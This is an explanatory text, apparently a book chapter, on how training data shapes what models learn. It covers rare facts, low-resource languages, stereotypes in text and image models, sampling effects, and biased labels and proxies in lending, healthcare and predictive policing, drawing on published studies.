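Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much text a model needs to learn a fact. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. For a question about where Dante was born, a document had to mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

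That is roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The counts are approximate because many documents mention two names without connecting them. Of 300 documents the researchers checked, one for each question, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

To test whether rare questions are just harder, Kandpal and colleagues compared the models with people who could read the relevant text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the C4 corpus, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had seldom answered them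 correctly. The documents, rather than some other difference between the questions, therefore probably account for much of the pattern.

*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found the same decline from famous to obscure subjects in OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. Academic questions were especially hard, with overall accuracy of about 10%. Even on the best-known academic subjects, GPT-4 answered only 16% of questions correctly and Llama 2 only 13%.

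As subjects became more obscure, Llama 2 gave more false answers, while GPT-4 gave fewer, so GPT-4 must have declined to answer more often. Neither failure gives users the fact they wanted, but after a refusal they at least know to look elsewhere. Two models trained on equally little text about a subject can therefore differ greatly in how often they mislead people about it.

### Whether larger models and search close the gap

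Larger models knew more rare facts in Kandpal and colleagues' tests, but they improved slowly with size. The researchers extrapolated the trend for the BLOOM models on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data. They estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model, to match people who could read the source text.

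That estimate is a poor guide to current models, because it assumed that developers would change only the number of parameters. When Kandpal and colleagues wrote, the largest models were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas Olmo 3's final mix has nearly 6 trillion. The trend shows that increasing size alone was an inefficient way to learn rare facts, but it doesn't rule out later models learning them.

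Adding more web text of the same kind is also inefficient. If accuracy rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in documents, a corpus five times as large would raise it by about 7 points. Switching to another general corpus wouldn't help much either, because the same facts are rare there too. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora. The correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order.

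Adding documents on a chosen subject should take less new text than enlarging the whole corpus. Going from 10 relevant documents to 100 takes either 90 new documents about that fact or a corpus ten times as large. This assumes that added documents work as well as those already in the corpus, which the study did not test. The same arithmetic suggests why closing a single specialist site to crawlers could affect what a model learns about a rare illness, even if the corpus barely shrinks.

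Search avoids much of the problem because the model can read about a fact when someone asks about it. Kandpal and colleagues gave models three Wikipedia paragraphs, found by keyword search, for each question. Accuracy improved for both common and rare facts, but more for rare ones. When the researchers supplied the correct passage instead, the models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had.

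The search step still had slightly more trouble finding passages about rare facts. Wikipedia is also unusually easy to search because its articles are open, well organised and mostly free of advertising. On the open web, paywalls and sales pages can get in the way. Search makes a model less dependent on its training data but more dependent on which pages the search can reach.

### Languages with little text

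Researchers call a language low-resource when little text or other data in it is available for training. Many languages with millions of speakers are low-resource because their speakers write less online or use English or another large language there. Like any group with few examples in the training data, such a language also contributes little to the average loss.

Some knowledge carries over from one language to another. A model can learn from English text that aspirin thins the blood, and may be able to give that fact in Welsh if its training data includes enough Welsh to connect the two languages. But it has to learn Welsh grammar and vocabulary mostly from Welsh text, and the same text is its only source for facts recorded only in Welsh, such as the history of a village chapel. A model working in a small language can therefore perform much better on international subjects than on local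 ones.

Kandpal and colleagues did not test how much factual knowledge carries over between languages. BLOOM's training data covered many languages, but they counted only English documents and asked only English questions. When a model fails on a question in Welsh, a tester can ask the same question in English. If the model then answers correctly, it has learned the fact but lacks the Welsh skills to use it, and translating the question into English may be enough. If it fails in both languages, it probably needs a source, and a search limited to Welsh pages may find none.

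Developers can give a small language more weight by repeating its text, but raising its share of a corpus from 0.01% to 1% would take about 100 copies of all the available text in that language. The experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues, in which moderate repetition did the most damage, suggest that so many copies could make the model worse. New text avoids that problem, and for many small languages the largest unused supply is probably in printed books, radio archives and other material that has never been on the web.

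## How stereotypes in text and images become predictions

A model can be biased about a group even if that group appears in its training set millions of times. Writers on the web mention women often, but more often alongside some jobs and activities than others. A model trained to predict text learns those connections and may apply them to people about whom it has no other information.

### From words that occur together to a prediction

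People write down what they find worth saying. A reporter covers a robbery on a street but not the thousands of evenings when nothing happened there. Writers also leave out what they expect readers to assume, so they may specify "male nurse" but seldom "female nurse". Word counts can therefore make something seem more or less common than it is.

Suppose that in a million sentences, "he" appears in 200,000, "she" in 100,000 and "engineer" in 1,000. If the words were unrelated, about 200 of the engineer sentences would contain "he" and 100 would contain "she". Suppose the actual numbers are 300 and 40. Researchers often measure the association with the logarithm of the actual number divided by the expected one, called pointwise mutual information:

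"engineer" and "he": log(300 / 200) = 0.41

"engineer" and "she": log(40 / 100) = −0.92

These sentences contain a general skew towards men and an extra skew for engineers. Next-token training reproduces both. If a sentence about an engineer gives no other clue, a model that matches the counts will choose "he" over "she" 88% of the time (300 out of 340), compared with 67% from the general skew alone.

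Researchers first measured such associations in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that arithmetic on these numbers could complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". In 2017, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues tested embeddings for ten associations that psychologists had found in people, such as men with careers and women with family, and found all ten. The same year, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues reported that a model that described pictures amplified a gender imbalance in its training data. Women were the cooks in about 67% of the training images of cooking, but in 84% of the model's predictions.

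### When stereotypes appear in training

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They used pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and recorded which sentence each checkpoint assigned a higher probability. A model with no overall preference would favour the stereotype in half the pairs.

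In a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply during about the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was acquiring basic language skills, and then changed little. The model also tended to favour a stereotype more strongly if its words occurred together more often in a sample of the training text. This correlation was absent before training but consistent after 2,000 training steps, both in OLMo 2 and in another model, Pythia.

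The correlation supports the co-occurrence explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not edit the text to see whether the stereotypes changed. They compared 25 models trained on different mixes of text, but the results were inconsistent. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to even on both of their tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised the overall score on one test by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

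Chance also affects these results. Ten models trained on the same data from different random starting points had similar overall scores, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points. A developer who changes the data and retrains once could easily mistake a chance difference for an improvement.

### How choosing likely words amplifies a skew

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software around it then picks one token. Suppose a model has learned from its training text to continue stories about managers with "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30%. Plain sampling picks tokens at those rates, so over many stories the split stays at 70 to 30.

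Developers often make the output more predictable by lowering a setting called temperature. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, give the effect on the odds of one option against another:

new odds = (original odds)^(1 / temperature)

The original odds are 70/30, or 2.33. A temperature of 0.5 squares them to 5.44, a split of about 84 to 16.

| Temperature | "He" | "She" |
|---|---|---|
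| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 (plain sampling) | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0 (always the likeliest word) | 100% | 0% |

Temperature often makes little difference to stereotype test scores. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) reports that most models' scores changed by less than 0.01 between temperatures of 0 and 1, although the score of xAI's Grok changed by 0.107. *SESGO* (2025) found similarly small changes in a Spanish-language test. One explanation is that the models were already nearly certain of their answers. If an answer's probability is 99% at a temperature of 1, it rises to 99.99% at 0.5 and falls to about 96% at 1.5.

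Raising the temperature is a poor way to remove a strong preference. In *B-score* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o still chose 7 about 40% of the time when asked to pick a digit at a temperature of 1.5.

Averages can also hide amplification. Che and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5 write stories about people in 60 occupations. Always choosing the most likely word raised the share of female main characters only from 78.6% to 81.7%. But if 70% of the stories about one job and 30% of those about another have female main characters, choosing the most likely word could change these shares to 100% and 0% without changing the average.

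Che and colleagues found much stronger effects in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. One of these models, LLaDA, initially gave a 66% probability to a female main character in a story about a manager, but only 21% of its finished stories had one.

Part of the problem was that LLaDA's default software proposes a word for every blank and keeps those with the highest probabilities. If "he" is more probable than "she", a proposed "he" is more likely to be kept than a proposed "she". Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more common option by about 2.3, which would reduce a 40% share for the less common option to 22%.

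That cannot explain why a female majority became a minority. The other cause was the order in which LLaDA filled the blanks. It started with the words it was most confident about, and these tended to create a male-leaning context before it reached the first pronoun. In stories where the model initially had no strong preference, 55% of main characters were male when it filled one blank at a time and 80% when it filled four at a time. Choosing the character's gender before writing anything else lowered the male share to 51–52%, without changing the model or its training data.

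### Stereotypes in image models

Image models learn from pictures paired with captions, so they can connect a word with the kind of people shown with it. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured these connections in about 400 million captioned images from Common Crawl. They used software to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in the pictures.

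The researchers took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated how often the people pictured for each word were women. They then had Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a larger collection of the same kind, draw people for the same words. In a linear fit, the share of women in the training images explained about 64% of the variation between words in the share of women it drew. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, the figure was 57% to 71%, depending on the test images.

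This is strong evidence that image models learn from co-occurrence. The 64% measures how well differences between words in the data predict differences between words in the model's output, not how much of the bias the data caused. A model that doubled every skew could fit a straight line just as well as one that copied the skews exactly. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who were not White.

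The captions associated some ethnic groups with crime much more than others. People who looked Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the collection would imply, people who looked Black 51% more often, and White people 22% less often. These figures reflect which events publishers photographed and how they described them, not who commits crimes.

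*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial image generators with 75 requests for a person at work, none of which specified a gender. Software classified the 965 resulting images, and its labels matched a human's on 96.4% of a sample.

| Type of job | Men in the images | Men in the US workforce | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated | 93.0% | 81.1% | +11.9 points |
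| Neutral | 68.3% | 49.8% | +18.5 points |
| Female-dominated | 22.5% | 17.0% | +5.5 points |

Contreras concludes that the generators amplify stereotypes. Amplified stereotypes should have reduced the share of men in female-dominated jobs, but on average men were overrepresented in all three job groups. A general tendency to draw men fits these averages better. The paper's text describes men as underrepresented in female-dominated jobs, which contradicts the averages, but the difference in that group was not statistically significant.

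The comparison also cannot show whether the generators amplified bias in their training data, because its baseline is workforce figures, not that data. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, found that the growth of images online has made gender bias worse. If men make up a larger share of engineers in online pictures than in the profession, a generator that copied that share would still draw too many men. Contreras also works for the company behind the testing tool, and used language models to look up the workforce figures.

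The results varied widely between generators. Runway's Gen-4 looked balanced overall, with men in 46.7% of its images, but men appeared in 96% of its images of male-dominated jobs and 4% of those of female-dominated jobs. Amazon's Nova Canvas had a similar overall share of men, 48.6%, but stereotyped jobs much less, with men in 64% and 37.5% of those images respectively. Each of these job figures comes from only 24 or 25 images.

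### When a word elsewhere in the scene is enough

A language model may apply a stereotype because of a word that has nothing to do with the person. If a user tells a model that a man likes yellow and asks what his job is, the model may output "school bus driver". *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether gender stereotypes work the same way.

Researchers chose 124 places, jobs and activities that people associate with women or men, and put each one into two kinds of sentence. In the first kind, a person was involved with the place, job or activity, for example by shopping at a cosmetics store. In the second, the person was only near it, for example by walking past the store. The researchers then asked nine models for the person's likely gender and compared the answers with those for a neutral sentence about someone walking down the street.

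When something associated with women was only nearby, the share of female answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the concepts, a nearby mention had 73% as much effect as direct involvement, even though walking past a cosmetics shop, unlike shopping there, is almost no evidence of a person's gender. The models therefore seem to have relied on associations between words as well as on evidence about the person.

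The size of the effect in ordinary use is less certain. The questions pressed the models to guess a gender, and eight of the nine were small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In a related measurement, neutral concepts also shifted predictions slightly towards women, so some of the increase may come from mentioning any specific place or activity.

### When other evidence outweighs word frequencies

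A speech translation study shows that word frequencies in the training data do not always determine a model's output. When an English speaker says "I have become a student", an Italian translator must choose between the masculine "diventato" and the feminine "diventata". *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compared translation models' choices with the frequency of each form in the training data.

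For the tested words, masculine forms averaged 68% to 71% of the training examples, depending on the language. But 86% to 92% of the feminine forms the main model chose were rarer in the training data than their masculine versions. Evidence from the speaker's voice outweighed how often each form appeared in training.

This is weaker evidence against co-occurrence learning than it seems. The masculine form was more common for most words, so even a perfect translator would mostly produce the rarer form for women. Next-token training teaches a model to predict words from everything available, and a speaker's voice can be a better clue than a word's overall frequency.

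A general skew towards masculine forms remained. Without the audio, the main model's average preference for masculine forms was 74% to 81%, higher than the share of masculine forms in the training data. Another type of model had a preference of only 63% to 64%, so amplification of the skew in the data was not inevitable. With the audio, the main model got 91% to 94% of masculine forms right but only 77% to 81% of feminine ones. Both types of model were small and trained on a single dataset, which made the comparison possible but limits what it shows about newer systems.

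### What post-training changes

Post-training can stop a model from stating stereotypes without removing the associations behind them. Yahia and colleagues compared three small models before and after post-training. The models' preference for stereotyped sentences about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. Their preference for stereotyped sentences about race fell slightly in all three.

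The researchers also disrupted each model's processing of the group named in a sentence, which weakened its preference for the stereotype. They then restored the preference by copying in internal signals from an undisturbed run. In the finished model, signals from the version before post-training worked about as well as the model's own, which suggests that post-training left the associations largely intact.

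These tests measured the probability a model assigns to a sentence, not what it writes to users, and other studies have found that the two can differ. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* reports that models can pass direct tests for bias but still make stereotyped choices, for example when matching the names Julia and Ben with words such as "home" and "work".

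Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested how dialect affects 12 models' judgments of people in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave the models short texts in African American Language and in standard American English, and asked about the writers without mentioning race. Some of the texts were translations of each other, so they differed only in dialect.

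The models associated the dialect with more negative traits than Americans had assigned to Black people in any of a series of surveys going back to 1933. They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to sentence them to death in an imaginary murder trial. Texts in other dialects and texts with errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing cannot fully explain it.

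When Hofmann and colleagues asked directly about African Americans, the models' answers were much more positive. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings, the strongest stereotypes were all positive when the question mentioned race and all negative when only the dialect suggested it. Raters can easily spot an insult to a named group, but they may never see the same request written in two dialects. Caricatures of the dialect in web corpora could add to the problem. The study does not cover models newer than GPT-4.

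Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for stereotypes in how much a model reasons before it answers. They adapted a psychological test in which people take longer to pair words when the pairing conflicts with a common association. They told each model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the reverse, and counted the tokens it used to reason about each name.

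Four of the five models used more tokens for the reversed pairing in most of the ten tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern for race and gender. Lee and Lai attribute this to safety training that made the model flag or reject stereotyped instructions. If so, token counts can reflect caution as well as the effort of going against an association. A longer chain of reasoning doesn't itself harm anyone, so the results are better evidence of how models process stereotypes than of how they treat people.

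More reasoning does not reliably reduce stereotyped word associations in language models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it reduced them in some models, but Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found no significant reduction across ten models. In their tests, stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical scenarios, so these associations may matter even if a model never states a stereotype.

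### When models overcorrect

Efforts to remove one skew can create another. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Stories can also be skewed in unexpected directions. Che and colleagues found that 78.6% of the characters in Qwen2.5's stories were female, although they did not establish whether post-training caused this.

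Models can also avoid mentioning gender. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to continue a line about a talking animal and collected 23,800 stories. The animal had no gender in 57.2% of the stories, was male in 40.6% and was female in 2.2%. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals male, compared with 40.2% for the older GPT-4o.

The researchers compared these stories with 1,327 that people had written from a nearly identical prompt. All the human stories were set at a river, so the fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories:

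| Author | No gender | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |
| Models | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |

Among animals with a gender, 75% were male in the human stories and 92% in the models' stories. The human stories came from readers of an online magazine, so they may not be typical. But published children's books are also more balanced than the models' stories. *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026) cites an analysis of 300 popular books in which male animals appeared twice as often as female ones. At that ratio, the full set of AI stories would have had about 3,400 female animals instead of 513.

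Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to use neutral language to avoid bias, and that this erased female characters. The differences between models only partly support that explanation. Olmo 3 avoided gender most often, in 85.3% of its stories, but had more female animals than GPT-5.1, which avoided gender least often. Neutral wording may have replaced some female characters, but when the models did give a character a gender, it was far more often male than female.

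### The dispute over the right baseline

Whether a model overcorrects depends on what its output should match. Nova Canvas drew men in 64% of its images of male-dominated jobs. That is too many if the right share is half, but too few if the right share is the US workforce figure of 81.1%. A third possible baseline is the share of men people believe work in those jobs.

For *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) told six models that a company had hired a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and asked for a personality assessment. They then compared the gap between the models' ratings of women and men with the gap between women's and men's self-ratings on the same questionnaire. The table shows the results for emotionality, which covers traits such as anxiety and sentimentality. A gap of 1 means that the average rating for women was one standard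 deviation higher than the average for men.

| Model and language | Gap in the model's ratings | Gap in people's self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Korean | 2.04 | 0.41 (South Korea) |
| GPT, English | 1.76 | 0.98 (United States) |
| Gemini, English | 0.81 | 0.98 (United States) |
| DeepSeek, Japanese | 0.52 | 0.47 (Japan) |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 0.11 | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |

Claude's ratings of male and female candidates in Korean were too far apart, whether the goal is equal ratings or ratings that match people's answers. DeepSeek's ratings in Chinese were almost equal, which is close to ideal for the first goal but greatly understates the difference for the second. The human figures are also an imperfect measure of belief, because describing oneself is different from judging a stranger, as a recruiter does.

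Equality is the most defensible baseline for a hiring assessment, since an average difference between women and men is weak evidence about a particular candidate. Workforce figures are more useful for checking whether a set of pictures is realistic, and human answers are more useful for checking whether a model stereotypes more than people do. Researchers can only find out whether a model has amplified the stereotypes in its training data by comparing its output with that data, which most companies do not publish.

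None of these percentages gives the right answer to a question about one unknown person. If a prompt includes only the fact that someone walked past a flower shop, the model's output should be that the person's gender can't be determined. Avoiding gender becomes a problem, though, when female characters disappear from thousands of stories.

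## How wrong labels and stand-in measures turn into unfair decisions

A classifier learns to reproduce its training labels, including the wrong ones. Some labels are mistakes, as when a clerk types "defaulted" instead of "repaid". Others accurately record the wrong thing, such as what a patient's care cost instead of how ill the patient was. Both can make a model unfair even to a group with plenty of examples in the training set.

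### Random errors and one-sided errors

Suppose that a random share r of a lender's labels are the opposite of what happened. Among borrowers whose true probability of repaying is p, the records will show a mixture of correct repayments and defaults mislabelled as repayments. A well-trained model will therefore learn:

learned probability = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = (1 − 2r)p + r

If r is 0.2, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, 0.6 becomes 0.56 and 0.4 becomes 0.44. Every score moves towards 0.5, but none crosses it as long as r is below 0.5, so a lender that approves everyone who scores above 0.5 will approve the same people.

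Random errors matter with other cut-offs. If the lender requires a score of 0.7, applicants need a true repayment probability of 0.83. Random errors can also harm a group whose records contain more of them. With error rates of 10% in group A and 30% in group B, two applicants who each have a 90% chance of repaying would score 0.82 and 0.66. A lender with money for only one loan would choose the applicant from group A.

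Label bias, meaning errors that run in one direction against one group, changes decisions even at a cut-off of 0.5. Suppose that the lender has recorded a share f of group B's repaid loans as defaults and that all its other labels are correct. For group B, the model learns:

learned probability = (1 − f)p

If f is 0.2, an applicant from group B needs a true probability of 0.625 to reach a score of 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Someone with a 60% chance of repaying would get a loan in group A but not in group B. If f is 0.5, nobody in group B can score above 0.5, even if they are certain to repay.

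### How proxy features direct the errors at one group

The calculation for group B assumes that the model can tell the groups apart. Developers often leave ethnicity and sex out of the inputs to prevent this, but the remaining inputs may include proxy features, such as a postcode, from which a model can predict a protected trait.

If the inputs contain no clue to group membership, the model has to give the same score to everyone with the same details. Suppose a quarter of the applicants with certain details belong to group B, they repay as often as the others, and 20% of group B's repaid loans have the wrong label. Then 5% of the repaid loans among these applicants have the wrong label, and the model learns 0.95p for all of them, where p is the true probability of repaying. Everyone needs a true probability of 0.526 to be approved, instead of 0.5 for group A and 0.625 for group B.

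Most real inputs fall between these extremes. The penalty then depends on how closely an applicant's details resemble those of group B, so someone from group A who lives in a mostly group B neighbourhood may also be refused a loan.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Ceccon and colleagues, who found that underrepresentation had little effect in most datasets, also tested label bias. They made eight comparisons using seven datasets, five of them tables of records and two sets of medical images. In the training data, they changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged and did not give the models the protected trait as an input.

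The table shows the gap in true positive rate, in percentage points, averaged over ten training runs. The last column shows how well another model could predict the protected trait from the other inputs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction and groups | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
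| High income, married and unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| No reoffending, White and Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Low violent crime, White and other communities | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, White and other Americans | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| Good credit, people over 25 and younger people | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Disease in chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
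| Tumours in skin photographs, lighter and darker skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Flipping 20% of the positive labels produced a statistically significant increase in four of the eight gaps, and flipping all of them did so in six.

The chest X-ray results show the difference between missing and mislabelled examples most clearly. Removing every woman from the training data raised the gap from 1 point to 6. Keeping the women but flipping 20% of their positive labels raised it to 9 points, and flipping all of them raised it to 48. With all of them flipped, the model recognised the disease in only 3% of the women who had it, down from 44%, while its rate for men rose from 46% to 52%. This is close to what the formula predicts, because the learned probability is zero for every woman when f is 1, and an X-ray reveals a person's sex almost perfectly.

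The reoffending data had much weaker proxies. Flipping all of the Black defendants' positive labels hardly changed the gap, but only because the model became nearly useless for everyone, which a developer who looked only at the gap would have missed. The share of people it correctly classified as not reoffending fell from 85% to 22% for White defendants and from 68% to 7% for Black defendants.

The proxies were also weak in the employment data, but the damage was smaller. White people made up 89% of the records, so even flipping every positive label in the other group changed only a small part of the training set.

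Ceccon and colleagues also removed the inputs most closely related to the protected trait, one at a time. As the proxies became weaker, flipped labels widened the gap less. This is stronger evidence for the proxy explanation than a comparison between datasets, which differ in many other ways. However, removing inputs also removes useful information, and an X-ray has no single column for sex to delete.

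### Why more examples can hurt a group

In six of the eight comparisons, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data produced a smaller gap than including it with 20% of its positive labels flipped. In the other two, the gaps were equal.

A model trained only on men's X-rays learns from correct labels, and it can apply what it learns to women if the disease looks the same in both sexes. A model also trained on mislabelled X-rays of women can learn the false pattern that women's scans are less likely to be positive. For a woman with a 60% chance of having the disease, the first model would give a score of 0.6 and the second 0.48. Adding more mislabelled scans of women would make the false pattern easier to learn.

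This result is less certain than the main one. The paper's summary of the comparison lists the X-rays and the reoffending data as exceptions, which does not match its separate results for removed groups and flipped labels. Some differences were also small compared with the variation between training runs. Ceccon and colleagues warn developers not to use their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest using scarce, well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing before training.

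The experiments do not prove that wrong labels generally do more harm than missing examples, because the relative harm depends on how many labels are wrong. A 20% error rate may be realistic in some settings and far too high in others. The researchers also flipped positive labels at random, while real errors probably cluster in certain cases, such as patients with unusual symptoms. Most of the datasets were tables of records, and several were small, so the results may not apply to larger systems.

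The test labels may be biased too. Software extracted the X-ray labels from radiologists' reports. If the radiologists missed more disease in women than in men, the test data would contain the same errors, and the original gap would be larger than 1 point.

### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

An accurate label can still be the wrong thing to predict. Developers often use a stand-in label, a recorded quantity, because nobody has recorded what they want to know. The best-documented example comes from American healthcare.

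Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to identify the patients likely to need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

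The tool used insurance claims from one year to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next. Its inputs included age, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. Patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

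The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, average costs in the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the hospital and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year.

All the patients had insurance, but insurance does not guarantee equal care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work, and that some Black patients may trust doctors less or receive worse treatment from them. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

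Leaving race out of the inputs could not fix this, because the inputs included past costs, which had the same skew as the label. A patient who received too little care one year would have low costs for that year, and so would look healthy the next.

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs with different labels. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

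| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. The newly selected group accounted for less of the future spending than the original group, but more of the future illness.

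The study's better-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The simulation used health information that no model would have in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label alone could achieve.

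Doctors did little to correct the scores. The hospital asked them to consider enrolling every patient above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been chosen at random within each level of risk. The difference was not statistically significant.

The tool's maker repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training method.

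Avoidable cost would be a more sensible label than total cost even for an insurer that cared only about money, because these programmes mostly work by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on routine care. There is still a case for predicting cost, since saving money is one purpose of the programmes and costs are easy to measure.

The number of chronic conditions is a stand-in too, because it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, a model trained on diagnoses will still underestimate their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues partly checked for this using laboratory tests and blood pressure readings, and found that Black patients were also sicker by those measures than white patients with the same score.

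### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Police departments have used software to predict where crime will happen, but they have no complete record of crime to train it on, only reports from the public and records of what officers saw or whom they arrested. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) points out that a model trained on this data may learn how people report crime and how police record it, as well as where it happens.

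PredPol, the best-known of these programs, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk of another in the same area. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites the objection that seismographs are everywhere and detect an earthquake wherever it happens, while police officers find crime only where they go.

If predictions decide where officers go, they also affect which new crimes enter the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this loop with an urn of balls in two colours, each colour standing for one area. Each day, a police officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

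Suppose that the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, area B will at first supply 52.4% of the new ones, which is its correct share:

0.11 / (0.10 + 0.11) = 0.524

But if the officer then goes to area B 52.4% of the time, its share of new records rises:

(0.524 × 0.11) / (0.476 × 0.10 + 0.524 × 0.11) = 0.548

Each crime recorded in an area makes the model send the officer there more often, which produces more records. Ensign and colleagues prove that if area B has more crime, the officer will eventually go only there. If the crime rates are equal, the visits settle at a split that depends on chance and the initial records, so the model never reflects the equal rates.

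The loop runs very slowly when crime rates are as close as 10% and 11%. If each area starts with 100 records, the urn typically reaches a 60–40 split only after about 14,000 new ones. The loop runs faster when the difference in crime is larger or the system discards old records.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The area with more drug use should have received 56.7% of the police. When the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, that area ended up with all of the police.

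### How strong the loop is in practice

The main objection to the urn model is that most police records begin with a call from the public, who can report a burglary even if no officer is nearby. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) estimates that victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, while officers on the scene report about 6%.

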